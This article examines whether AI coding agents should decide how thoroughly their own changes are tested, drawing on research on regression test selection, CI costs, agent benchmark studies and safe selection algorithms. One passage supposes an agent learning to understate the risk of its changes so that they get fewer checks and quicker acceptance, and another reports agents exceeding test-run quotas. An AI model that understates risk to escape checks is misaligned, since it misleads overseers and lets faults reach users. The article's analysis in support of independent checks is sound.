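# Should AI agents choose how thoroughly their own changes are verified?

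## Changes, tests and the question of who decides

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits it and runs commands with little human direction. When it finishes a piece of work, it submits a change, which is a set of edits that go in together. Developers also call this a diff, a patch or a pull request. The project then checks the change before making it part of the program. It may run all of its automated tests or only a few, may ask for a review, and may release the new version to a small share of users first. Verification depth is the amount of checking a change gets before the project accepts it.

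Thorough verification takes time and money, and on most changes it finds nothing, so teams would like to save it for the changes that need it. The agent that wrote a change can usually rate its risk, but it is an open question whether that rating should determine how much checking follows.

### Tests and continuous integration

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A project's tests make up its test suite. Developers rerun existing tests after a change mainly to catch regressions, which are faults the change introduces in something that worked before.

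The simplest policy is to rerun the whole suite after every change, which Graves, Harrold and colleagues (2001) call "retest all" in *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques*. The alternative is regression test selection, which means choosing which existing tests to rerun. If T is the full suite and T′ the chosen part, selection saves money only when A + E(T′) is less than E(T), where A is the cost of choosing the tests and E is the cost of running them and checking their results. The danger is that T′ leaves out a test that would have failed on the change. Graves and colleagues also report that developers who have neither the time for a full run nor a tool for choosing tests often rely on "hunches" about which tests relate to the code they changed.

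Most large projects run their tests through continuous integration (CI). Developers merge small changes into a shared version of the program many times a day, and servers build and test the result automatically. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski, 2026) describes how this works for the Firefox browser. Most changes first land on Autoland, a branch (a parallel copy of the code) that receives thousands of changes a month. Each upload may trigger hundreds of jobs that measure speed and memory use. If a measurement gets significantly worse, the system raises an alert, and engineers called performance sheriffs work out which change caused it.

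Developers call a run "green" when everything in it passes. Green means the same thing for every change under retest-all, but under selection two changes can both be green after quite different tests. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) lists this drawback among the consequences of running only the affected tests.

### From task to submitted change

An agent works in a loop. It picks an action, carries it out through a tool such as a file editor or a command line, reads the result and picks the next action. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The agent receives a bug report and opens the file named in it. It finds a wrong comparison operator, corrects it, runs the tests in that file's directory and outputs a patch.

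*Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a range of human oversight, from a developer approving each action by hand to an agent taking a bug report and returning a complete pull request for review. On GitHub, the largest host of shared code, the pull request then triggers automated steps, which include checking whether the edits merge cleanly, enforcing rules that protect important branches, and running the project's tests through the GitHub Actions service.

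More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which drew on GitHub's annual report. That came to 110 million pull requests.

### Why projects do not run everything

Retest-all is the obvious policy for a small library whose suite finishes in a minute, but it can be impractical for a large project. Sayedsalehi and colleagues simulated what would happen if Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, ran its full performance suite on every change. The number of test runs rose from 387,422 to 12.6 million. The average wait for a first result rose from 6.6 hours to 4,999 hours, or about seven months, because jobs arrived faster than the machines could clear them. As a result, retest-all was the slowest policy at finding faulty changes. Performance tests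 are an extreme case because they take longer than ordinary tests and often need dedicated hardware, but even running only a selection of them costs Mozilla about $390,000 every three months.

Other companies face similar pressure. The company described in *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) has over 40,000 repositories, and in its large, busy projects it stopped running all the tests after every change and ran them in nightly batches instead. GitHub Actions ran 500 million minutes of jobs a week in 2023, 1 billion in 2025, and 2.1 billion in a single unfinished week in early April 2026. These figures come from GitHub's chief operating officer and appear in Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026). In *An update on GitHub availability* (2026), GitHub said it was planning for thirty times its existing scale, mainly because of agents.

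Testing takes people's time as well as machine time, because somebody has to look into each failure, and some failures are false alarms from unreliable tests. At Microsoft, Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, put machine time at $0.03 a minute and the average inspection of a failed test at $9.60. At those rates, inspecting one false alarm costs as much as running a machine for over five hours.

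Even a full test run can leave much of a change unchecked. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents and measured how much of the changed code the existing tests execute. The tests executed 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines. Rerunning the entire suite on such a change provides very little information about it, which is one reason verification depth has to include review and staged release as well as tests.

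### When extra checks are worth their cost

If checking is expensive and most changes are sound, it seems natural to check the risky ones harder. A simple rule captures the idea. Run the extra checks when

p × m × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change is faulty, m the share of faults that only the extra checks would catch, L the loss from a fault that escapes, and c the cost of the extra checks. The left-hand side is the loss that the extra checks can be expected to prevent. It leaves out faults that the ordinary checks would catch anyway and faults that no check would catch, because the extra checks would not change the outcome for either.

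Suppose a change has a 2% chance of being faulty, 30% of faults would get past everything except the extra checks, an escaped fault costs $5,000, and the checks cost $20. The expected saving from the checks is 0.02 × 0.30 × $5,000 = $30, which is more than their $20 cost, so they should run. If the agent instead reports a 1% chance for the same change, the expected saving falls to $15 and the checks don't run. The tipping point is a reported chance of about 1.3%.

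If the true figure was 2%, each skipped check saves $20 but gives up $30 of protection. Over a thousand such changes, the project saves $20,000 on checking and can expect six more escaped faults, which cost $30,000. The accounts would not show the mistake at the time, because the faults turn up after the savings have been recorded.

Who supplies p therefore matters a great deal, because p is specific to each change and a new change has no record to look up. The other quantities are easier to determine from outside. A project can get c from its bills and can roughly estimate L and m for broad classes of change from its own records. The estimate of m needs some care. Where no existing test touches the changed lines, running more of the existing suite has an m near zero, and the money is better spent on a reviewer.

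Herzig and colleagues built a rule of this kind into a tool called THEO, using probabilities from each test's history. For example, a ten-minute test might have found seven real defects and raised four false alarms in its last hundred runs. Running it costs $0.30 in machine time plus a 4% chance of a $9.60 inspection, or about $0.68. Skipping it costs 7% of $4.20, or about $0.29, for every hour that an escaped defect would delay one developer. Running the test is therefore cheaper than skipping it if an escaped defect would delay developers by more than about 2.3 hours in total.

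In a replay of past development of three Microsoft products, THEO would have skipped 40.6% of test runs for Windows. As a result, 0.2% of defects would have escaped at least one run that would have caught them, but none would have reached the main branch. For Dynamics, a line of business software, it would have skipped just over half of the runs, and 13.4% of defects would have escaped for a time. These results are encouraging, but they were obtained under two conditions that an agent-run scheme might lack. The author of a change had no influence on the probabilities, and the tool could skip a test only if the same test was due to run later on the same code, so skipping only postponed a check.

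### What makes a risk estimate good

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a change is faulty, sometimes combined with how bad the fault would be. It can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the ratings are calibrated, about 30% of the changes rated at 30% turn out faulty. Discrimination is the ability to rate faulty changes as riskier than sound ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked faulty change has a higher rating than a randomly picked sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because wet and dry days get the same forecast.

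The opposite failure is just as possible. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a medical model that predicts a 7% risk for high-risk patients and a 1% risk for low-risk patients, when the observed rates are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the groups correctly but understates both risks by a factor of ten.

The two failures have different effects under the decision rule. Suppose half of a project's changes have a true risk of 0.5% and half have a true risk of 3.5%. If an agent reports 2% for all of them, it is calibrated on average, and the project runs the extra checks every time. This wastes money on the safer half, where each $20 check provides $7.50 worth of protection, but does no other harm. If an agent ranks the changes perfectly but reports a fifth of the true risk, it gives 0.1% and 0.7%. Both are below the tipping point, so no change gets the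 extra checks.

A good AUROC alone, then, doesn't justify comparing an estimate with a fixed threshold. The systematic reviews of medical prediction cited in *Calibration* found that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination, which AUROC measures, although calibration matters most when someone will act on the estimate.

### Checks used while working and checks that decide acceptance

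An agent can choose tests for two quite different purposes, and only one of them is in dispute.

An agent runs tests during a task to guide its work. In *First run the tests*, the programmer Simon Willison advises opening each session on an existing project by telling the agent to run the tests. The agent learns how to run the suite, gets a rough idea of the project's size, and becomes much more likely to test its own edits later. Few would object to the agent picking whichever tests it finds useful at this stage. In the bug-fixing example above, the agent ran only the tests in one directory. If its edit broke something elsewhere, a later, independent check can still catch the problem. The submission would then be rejected and need another round of work.

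The checks that decide whether a change is accepted have no later check behind them, so a fault they miss reaches other developers or users. The benchmarks that researchers use to score coding agents don't let the agent decide whether its own change is accepted. As Ayyad and colleagues describe it, a fix counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and those that passed before still do, however the agent produced it.

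The same command can serve as a working check or an acceptance check. If a project merges a change because the agent ran some tests and reported success, the agent's working checks have become the acceptance checks, whether or not anyone intended that. The distinction also blurs over time. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the tests agents write become part of long-lived suites. Those tests then help determine whether later changes are accepted.

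There are three main options for who or what sets the depth of the acceptance checks. The agent could set it, using what it knows about its own change. A fixed rule could set it based on facts such as which files the change touches and which tests depend on them. The strictest such rules are designed for safe selection, which, under stated conditions, includes every existing test that would reveal a fault in the changed program. Or the project could use a separate risk model, trained on past changes and their outcomes, to score each change.

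## The case for letting the agent decide

While working on a change, a coding agent opens some files and not others, tries edits that fail, and settles on one reading of an ambiguous request. Almost none of this appears in the finished diff. Suppose two agents each raise a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. One has traced all the code that depends on the value, and the other has guessed that nothing does. The diffs are identical, so a rule based only on the diff must assign them the same checks, even though the guess is much riskier. If the agents reported this difference honestly, the project could check the second change more thoroughly. A separate model could get some of this information from the session log, but the log may not show whatever internal signal of doubt the agent has.

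The possible savings are large. In the earlier example, an escaped fault costs $5,000, the extra checks cost $20 per change, and 30% of faults would escape without them. Suppose that out of 1,000 changes, 900 have a 0.5% chance of being faulty and 100 have a 15.5% chance, for an average of 2%. Checking all of them costs $20,000 and prevents $30,000 of expected losses, a net gain of $10,000. But $18,000 of the cost is spent on the 900 safer changes, where the checks prevent only $6,750 of expected losses. An agent that could identify the 100 risky changes and check only those would cut the cost to $2,000 and raise the net gain to $21,250.

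The agent would not have to find all the risky changes. If it flagged 48 of the 100 and none of the safe ones, the project would still do slightly better than by checking every change.

### Developers already pick their own tests

Human programmers have long chosen how thoroughly to test their own changes. *An Empirical Evaluation and Comparison of Manual and Automated Test Selection* (Gligoric, Negara and colleagues, 2014) recorded 14 developers on 17 projects over three months, using a plug-in for their code editor. The developers ran a single test in 62% of the 5,757 test sessions. When they ran more than one, they left out some of the available tests 59% of the time, averaged across projects. Their testing took 2,113 minutes in total. Running every test every time would have taken an estimated 23,806 minutes, about eleven times as long.

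The developers' choices were rough. They ran only slightly more of the suite after large edits than after small ones (a rank correlation of 0.28). For one large project, the researchers compared developers' choices in 450 sessions with the tests selected by FaultTracer, a research tool designed for safe selection. In 74% of the sessions, the developer left out at least one test that the tool selected. A test affected by a change may still pass, so these omissions did not necessarily miss failures, but they suggest that people are poor at working out what their own edits can affect.

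Developers commonly reran one failing test until it passed, and then ran most or all of the suite to look for regressions. This precedent supports letting an agent choose which checks to run while it works, but gives less support for letting it choose the checks its change must pass to be accepted.

### What happens when agents run fewer tests

The most direct evidence that agents could test less comes from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026). *To Run or Not to Run* studies program repair on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and a copy of the code and writes a patch, which is graded with the benchmark's own tests.

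The researchers first analyzed 7,745 public traces, which are full logs of agents' repair attempts, from four agents and twelve language models. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. GPT-5.2 in a minimal agent averaged 2.0 runs, and Claude 4 Sonnet in another agent averaged 18.7. Agents therefore already differ about ninefold in how much they test when they choose for themselves.

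Then came a controlled experiment. Three agents attempted the same 200 tasks, half from a set called SWE-bench Lite and half from one called SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (running GPT-5.2) are commercial products. OpenCode is open-source, and here it ran a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent worked under five settings, which made 3,000 repair attempts:

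- Prohibited: the prompt forbids running tests or project scripts, and the machine lacks the software the project depends on.
- Quota-1 and Quota-3: the prompt gives the agent a budget of one or three test runs.
- Budget-Guided: the agent may run anything, but the prompt asks it to be mindful of the cost.
- Unrestricted: the prompt sets no limit.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved, followed by what Prohibited saved compared with Unrestricted.

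| Agent and task set | Prohibited | Quota-1 | Quota-3 | Budget-Guided | Unrestricted | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 | 62% | 54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 | 14% | 8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 | 1% | none |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 26% | 43% |
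| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 68% | 67% |

Prohibiting test runs lowered the two commercial agents' resolve rate (the share of tasks solved) by only 1.25 percentage points on average. Without test runs, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, and took about half the time. Codex saved little, because test output is a small part of the text it processes. A company that bans test runs also doesn't have to maintain a test environment for every repository its agents work on.

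The gap may be somewhat larger than 1.25 points. None of the differences between Prohibited and Unrestricted is statistically significant, but each row covers only 100 tasks. Only Codex on Verified passed a formal test of whether the two settings were equivalent to within five points. Claude Code also still attempted about 0.8 test runs per task despite the ban, and roughly half of those gave it a usable result. When the researchers blocked the test commands, Claude Code solved 63 of the Verified tasks, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely.

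The models may also have seen the published fixes during training. If so, tests would add little on these tasks but might still help on new work. Lin and colleagues found that the patches from the two settings were usually different, which is evidence against simple recitation. They also point out that OpenCode's model predates the Verified set and shows the same small gap. This offers only limited support, because the underlying bug reports are older than the set and OpenCode solved only about a tenth of the tasks in either setting.

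### Why treat test runs as a budget item

Across the three agents, 547 of the 600 agent-task pairs had the same outcome whether or not the agent was allowed to run tests. In 29 pairs the agent succeeded only when it was allowed to run them, and in 24 only when it wasn't. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why test runs made so little difference. On the tasks they solved in both settings, the commercial agents edited a correct file more than 95% of the time either way, so they rarely needed a test run to locate the bug. They also finished 54–66% of tasks with a single edit, and on many of these a later test run could only confirm a fix that was already right.

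Running tests did not clearly help more on harder bugs. On the 13 Verified tasks whose official fix touched four or more separate places, Claude Code solved six without test runs and three with them. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that testing does harm, but they don't support a simple rule of testing more when the change is bigger.

Lin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of executing code instead of doing it by default. They suggest that agents could learn to request a run only when the expected information outweighs the risk of being misled. This rule is close to the one in the previous section, with the agent estimating the benefit.

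The experiment tests that idea only roughly. In Budget-Guided, the closest setting, Claude Code attempted 16–21% fewer test runs than in Unrestricted and solved about as many tasks. Codex attempted 29–34% fewer and solved two fewer tasks on Lite and four fewer on Verified, though those differences could be due to chance. So both agents attempted fewer runs when asked, but the results don't show whether they dropped the right ones. They were also bad at keeping to a limit. With a quota of one, Claude Code attempted more than six runs per task.

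Other research also found that more testing by the agent does not reliably mean more solved tasks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When instructed in a revised prompt not to write new tests, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 33% fewer tokens and solved 9 fewer tasks. Neither drop in solved tasks is statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a true loss of about six percentage points.

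Limiting token use too tightly can also make an agent less successful. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) put a hard cap on the tokens that small open models could use on short repair tasks. The success rate fell from 73.5% to 53.5%. Telling the model about the cap raised it to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of the same length raised it to 60.7%, so knowing the budget gave no benefit of its own. The cap cut off repair attempts as well as checks, so it was harsher than skipping tests. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that an agent will use a limited budget well just because it knows the limit.

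### A test can be useless for repair and useful as a gate

One finding from Lin and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without test runs. Among the failures where the agent had tested its patch, at least one of its own test runs had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex, but the benchmark's tests then rejected the patch.

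An agent that saw one test run pass may also have seen others fail, but passing runs were about as common on the tasks the agents failed as on those they solved. After the first edit, 49% of Claude Code's test runs passed on tasks it solved and 41% on tasks it failed. For Codex, the figures were 52% and 56%. A passing run was therefore weak evidence that Claude Code had fixed the bug and no evidence that Codex had. An agent that bases its risk estimate on such runs will underestimate the risk of many faulty changes.

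This is compatible with the small gap in resolve rates, because running a test during repair helps only if it leads the agent to a better patch. A test at acceptance helps if it keeps a bad patch out, whether or not the agent could have repaired it.

Suppose an agent gets 64 of 100 tasks right whether or not it runs tests. A project that accepts every change takes in 36 faulty ones. If the project first runs tests that reject 30 of the faulty changes and none of the good ones, it takes in only 6, though the agent's resolve rate is still 64%.

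The experiment could not have detected a benefit of this kind. Lin and colleagues varied the checks agents ran while working, but every patch then went through the same independent official grading. Their result is therefore about how much an agent needs to test when someone else will test its work later.

SWE-bench's official grading is also narrower than a full test suite, because it runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original bug. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches that had passed this grading. Across three earlier tools, an average of 7.8% of the patches failed. If agents that skip tests cause more regressions in distant parts of a program, much of that damage would be missing from the resolve rates in the table.

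Some faults get past the full suite too. In one of the bugs that Wang and colleagues examined, a mathematics library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so the library then accepted coordinates that were in fact imaginary. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, and only a newly generated test exposed the fault.

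### Savings that need no risk estimate

Some checks are wasteful, and agents can safely drop them. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 traces from Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler agent run with three different models. They found three common kinds of waste: rereading code the agent had already retrieved, writing near-copies of earlier scripts, and rerunning the same tests with no new edit in between. Repeated test runs occurred in 50–83% of tasks and made up as much as 5.4% of the cost. In an extreme case, an agent ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without changing the patch, until it ran out of steps.

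Hu and colleagues then added seven rules to the agents' instructions. Under these rules, an agent should skip reads it cannot justify, revise an existing script instead of writing a new variant, save test output to a file and search it there, and rerun a test only if the source code has changed. The researchers tried the rules in eight settings, pairing each of the four configurations with two sets of new tasks. Costs fell by 8–42% in six settings and stayed within the normal variation between runs in the other two. Success rates also stayed within that variation, except that Claude Code's success rate on the Verified tasks fell by 1.5 percentage points.

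That is a good benefit, but most of it has little to do with what only the agent knows. A simple script can check whether the code has changed since the last test run, so a project could block repeated runs without asking the agent how risky its change is.

The last rule does call for judgement. Under this rule, an agent stuck on a side problem, such as a broken test environment, should submit its best solution even if it cannot fully verify that solution. This is sensible on a benchmark, where a wrong patch scores the same as no patch. In a real project, a wrong patch can do far more damage than a missing one, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their success measure may miss regressions.

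Each model was also asked to write its own rules from records of past work. Under the rules MiniMax-M3 wrote, the agent should test the modules closest to its change and leave broader coverage to the project's CI. That works if the CI system runs the broader tests. If it instead uses the agent's risk estimate to decide what to run, the agent and the project are each relying on the other for broad testing, and the broader tests may never run.

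### What the agent's estimate has to do

These studies make a good case for letting agents save effort while they work. To extend that case to deciding whether a change is accepted, supporters have to show that the agent's risk estimate gives the project information it couldn't get more safely elsewhere. The estimate has to distinguish sound changes from faulty ones that look the same in the diff, since a fixed rule or a separate risk model can already use anything visible there. It also has to be calibrated well enough to compare with a fixed threshold, and measurements often find that agents are overconfident in their own work.

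The estimate must then stay informative once it determines how thoroughly a change is checked. In a trial where the estimate doesn't affect checking, an agent gains nothing by calling a risky change safe. When a low estimate means fewer checks and quicker acceptance, training that rewards accepted changes may teach the agent to give lower estimates. In the example of 1,000 changes, an agent that flagged 60 of the 100 risky ones during a trial would produce a net gain of $12,750, compared with $10,000 from checking everything. If it flagged only 30 once its estimates determined the checking, the net gain would fall to $6,375, and checking every change would have been better.

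## The case for a fixed rule: safe test selection

A fixed rule selects checks based on facts about the change, such as which lines differ and which tests have run those lines before. The author's confidence doesn't affect the selection, so the two agents that raised the same timeout, one after tracing its uses and one on a guess, would get the same tests.

Although the guess is riskier, supporters of safe selection can argue that the difference doesn't matter for the tests the rule leaves out. In the decision rule p × m × L > c, m is the share of faults that only the extra checks would catch. If the change cannot make the omitted tests fail, m is zero for them, and running them wastes money however large p is. A project that can establish this can skip those tests without estimating p.

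### Which tests can reveal a fault

The standard definitions come from Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*. They compare a program P with its changed version P′ and sort the existing tests into three overlapping groups:

- A fault-revealing test makes P′ fail, which means that P′ gives an output its specification doesn't allow.
- A modification-revealing test gives different outputs on P and P′.
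- A modification-traversing test runs new or modified code in P′, or used to run code in P that the change deleted.

A project wants to run the fault-revealing tests, but no algorithm can pick out exactly those tests for every program. Modification-traversing tests are much easier to find, because a tool can compare the two versions of the code and look up which tests ran the parts that differ. Rothermel and Harrold connect the two groups with three assumptions:

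- Every test finished and gave the correct output on the old program.
- The project can tell which tests are obsolete, meaning that their input or expected output is wrong under the new specification.
- When the project tests P′, everything that could affect the output, apart from the code, is the same as it was for P. They call this controlled regression testing.

A test that is not obsolete gave the right output before the code changed and should give the same output afterward, so it can fail only if its output changes. If everything except the code is held constant, its output can change only if it runs different code. Every non-obsolete test that reveals a fault is therefore modification-traversing, so a project that runs all the modification-traversing tests will not miss any of these fault-revealing tests.

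The definition includes deleted code because deleting code can break other code that hasn't changed. Suppose a program switches the terminal to graphics mode and then draws a line. If a change deletes the command that switches modes, the drawing command may no longer work, even though its text is the same. A tool that looked only for new or edited lines in P′ would find nothing to test.

Rothermel and Harrold also define two measures for comparing selection methods. Inclusiveness is the percentage of modification-revealing tests that a method selects. Precision is the percentage of the other tests that it leaves out. Suppose a suite has 50 tests, and 8 of them would give a different output after a change. A method that selects 6 of those 8 and 21 of the other 42 is 75% inclusive and 50% precise. Retest-all is 100% inclusive and 0% precise. A method is safe only if it is 100% inclusive for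 every program, every change and every test suite.

### How SelectTests works

The best-known safe method is SelectTests, an algorithm that Rothermel and Harrold published in 1997 in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*. It uses control flow graphs, in which each node is a statement and each edge leads to a statement that can run next. A condition has two outgoing edges, labelled true and false.

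Before any change arrives, the project runs its suite once on the old version and records which tests cross each edge. SelectTests then works as follows:

1. Build one graph for the old version of the code and one for the new version.
2. Start at the entry of both graphs and move through them together, always following edges with the same label.
3. At each step, compare the text of the two statements just reached. If they match, carry on to the statements after them.
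4. If they differ, select every test that crossed the old edge leading to that point, and go no further along that path.
5. Stop when every path has ended at a difference, at the exit, or at a pair of statements that the algorithm has already compared.

Stopping at the first difference on a path loses nothing, because the algorithm has already selected every test that got that far.

Rothermel and Harrold illustrate this with a procedure called avg, which averages the numbers in a file and reports an error if any is negative. In the table below, D stands for the variable declarations, S for an ordinary statement and P for a condition. P3 checks whether there is another number to process, and P4 checks whether that number is negative.

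| Test | File contents | Output | Path through the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | nothing | 0 | D, S1, S2, P3, S9, S10 |
| t2 | −1 | error | D, S1, S2, P3, P4, S5 |
| t3 | 1 2 3 | 2 | D, S1, S2, P3, then P4, S6, S7, S8, P3 for each number, then S9, S10 |

A programmer now adds a statement, S5a, just before S5 in the error-handling branch and mistakenly deletes S7.

The two graphs match from the entry to P3, where the path splits. If there are no more numbers, both versions go to S9, S10 and the exit, which all match, so the algorithm selects no tests there. If there is another number, both versions go to P4, which is unchanged, and the path splits again. For a negative number, the old version goes to S5 and the new one to S5a. These differ, so the algorithm looks up which tests crossed the edge from P4 to S5 and selects t2. For any other number, both versions go to S6, then the old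 one goes to S7 and the new one to S8, so the algorithm selects t3, the test that crossed the edge from S6 to S7.

The algorithm selects t2 and t3. It drops t1 because an empty file never causes the edited code to run. It must keep t3 because no other test ran the deleted statement. Many other selection methods of the time would have left out t2 or t3.

Which tests the algorithm selects depends on where the edit is. It would have selected only t3 if the programmer had just deleted S7, and only t2 if the programmer had just added S5a. If the programmer edits the condition at P4, the algorithm selects both. If the programmer adds a check at the start of the procedure, the algorithm selects all three tests, because every run passes through that check.

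The same approach extends to whole programs. When the walk reaches a call to another procedure, the algorithm walks that procedure's graphs too. If every route through the procedure meets a change, the algorithm has already selected all the tests that enter it, so it skips the code after the call.

Changing a declaration can make a program fail even if every executable statement stays the same, for example by halving the size of a number's storage. SelectTests treats the declarations as a node at the start of each procedure, so if one of them changes, it selects every test that enters the procedure. A refined version selects only the tests that reach a statement that uses the affected variable.

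### The safety theorem and its condition

Rothermel and Harrold prove that SelectTests is safe for controlled regression testing. The proof has two steps.

The first step shows that if a test runs different code in the two versions, the difference must show up at a place where the graphs can be compared. Before the first statement that differs, the old and new runs pass through matching statements along edges with the same labels. They therefore reach a matching position in the two graphs, from which the test goes on to a different statement in each version.

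The remaining step is to show that the algorithm visits every such position. SelectTests compares all pairs of statements that two runs could reach in this way. Wherever the next statements differ, it selects all the tests that crossed the old edge, which must include the test in question. The algorithm tracks pairs of statements because one old statement can correspond to several places in the new version. If it marked each old statement as done after one visit, it could skip a comparison and miss a test.

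SelectTests therefore selects every modification-traversing test. Under the three assumptions, these include every fault-revealing test that is still valid, so the method is safe.

The theorem depends on controlled regression testing, and real projects often break that condition. Rothermel and Harrold give the example of moving a program to a computer with less memory, where a test can fail without running any changed code. Programs that depend on timing, chance or outside systems can also break the condition, and so can ordinary maintenance. If a coding agent upgrades an outside library or edits a configuration file, the program may behave differently even though its old and new control flow graphs are identical, and SelectTests would then select no tests.

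Rothermel and Harrold reply that a project cannot be sure of testing behaviour it cannot reproduce under controlled conditions. They would rather make more tests controllable than give up the condition. This is a fair answer for a fault that appears only under rare timing, since a full run could miss it too. It is less convincing for the library upgrade, where a full run might well have found the failure. A practical rule has to treat libraries and configuration files as part of the code, or require a full run when one of them changes.

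### Why some of the selected tests find nothing

Any safe method will sometimes run tests unnecessarily, because no method can be both safe and perfectly precise. Suppose a program prints 1 and a test expects 1. A change inserts a long computation with no side effects before the print statement. If the computation finishes, the test still passes, and a perfectly precise method has to leave the test out. If it runs forever, the test fails, and a safe method has to include it. A method that was both safe and perfectly precise could therefore tell whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general.

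A safe method runs a test whenever it can't rule out a failure, so harmless edits trigger tests too. If an agent rearranges nested conditions without changing what they do, SelectTests still selects the tests that pass through them.

The time this saves varies widely. Rothermel and Harrold tested the whole-program version on seven small C programs with a total of 132 faulty versions. It selected 55.6% of the tests on average. After subtracting the time spent on analysis, the savings ranged from 4% for one program to 53% for another. Even within a single program, the number of tests selected ranged from 52 to all 5,542, depending on the edit.

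The researchers also studied part of an internet game, with about 49,000 lines of code, five real later versions and 1,035 tests they wrote from the user documentation. The method selected 4.8% of the tests and cut testing time by 82% to 93%. Their tools could not analyze 15% of the procedures, so the researchers simulated the selection and estimated the analysis time. They had expected greater savings on larger programs, and found that savings also depend on the program's structure, the location of the changes and how much of the code the tests cover. Safe selection may save the most time on the large programs where retest-all takes longest.

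If the tests that reach the changed code still take too long to run, someone might run only a few of them, but this can easily miss a fault. In one faulty version of the small C programs, 4,658 tests ran the changed code and only 3 exposed the fault. One of those tests picked at random would have a 0.064% chance of finding it, and a random sample of about 960 would find it half the time. In another version, 302 of the 1,012 selected tests exposed the fault, so a single random pick would find it 29.8% of the time.

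These faults were harder to find than average, because the people who planted them discarded any that more than 350 tests could detect. An agent that knows its own edit might also choose tests better than chance. But it would have to know which unusual input triggers a mistake it hasn't noticed, and an agent that knew this would probably have fixed the mistake already. Running every test that executes the changed code doesn't require this knowledge. Gligoric and colleagues found that human developers often don't run all of those tests.

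### From statements to files and build targets

Comparing individual statements gives precise results, but the analysis and the recording of every edge that every test crosses both take time. According to *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes* (2023), methods that aim to be both safe and precise are often slower than rerunning all the tests. Newer tools therefore work with larger units of code. They select more tests than necessary but take much less time to choose them.

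*Regression Test Selection* (Gligoric, 2015) presents Ekstazi, a tool of this kind for Java. While a test runs, Ekstazi records which files it uses, including the compiled file for each class (the basic unit of code in Java). After a change, Ekstazi reruns only the tests that used at least one changed file, without comparing graphs. On 615 revisions of 32 projects, it cut testing time by 32% on average compared with running every test.

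The saving is much smaller than in the study of the internet game, but the two studies used different programs, so their figures don't directly compare the methods. Because Ekstazi works with whole files, it reruns some tests unnecessarily. If a change edits one method in a class of twenty, Ekstazi also reruns tests that use only the other nineteen.

A tool can recover some of this precision without giving up safety. *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes* gives the example of a change that only deletes a method from a class with no subclasses and no superclass except Java's root class. If the program still compiles, nothing in it was calling the method, so tests that merely use the class don't have to run again. Using rules like this one, the paper's tool selected 41.7% fewer tests than Ekstazi.

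Large companies with code in many languages often use build dependencies instead. A build tool such as Google's open-source Bazel divides a code base into targets. A target might be a library, a program or a group of tests, and each one lists the files and other targets it needs. To choose tests, the tool finds the targets that contain the changed files, then the targets that need those, and so on until it finds no more. It runs every group of tests it found.

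Suppose a payments library depends on a currency library, and a checkout program and a refunds program both depend on the payments library. If the currency library is edited, the rule selects the tests for all four. If the refunds program is edited, the rule selects only that program's tests, unless something else depends on it.

This method is usually less precise than Ekstazi, because it runs every test group that could have used the changed file, even if the group never did. A change to a library that everything depends on selects nearly the whole suite. But the method needs no record of earlier test runs, and it can cover the library upgrades and configuration edits that SelectTests would miss, as long as the project lists those files as inputs.

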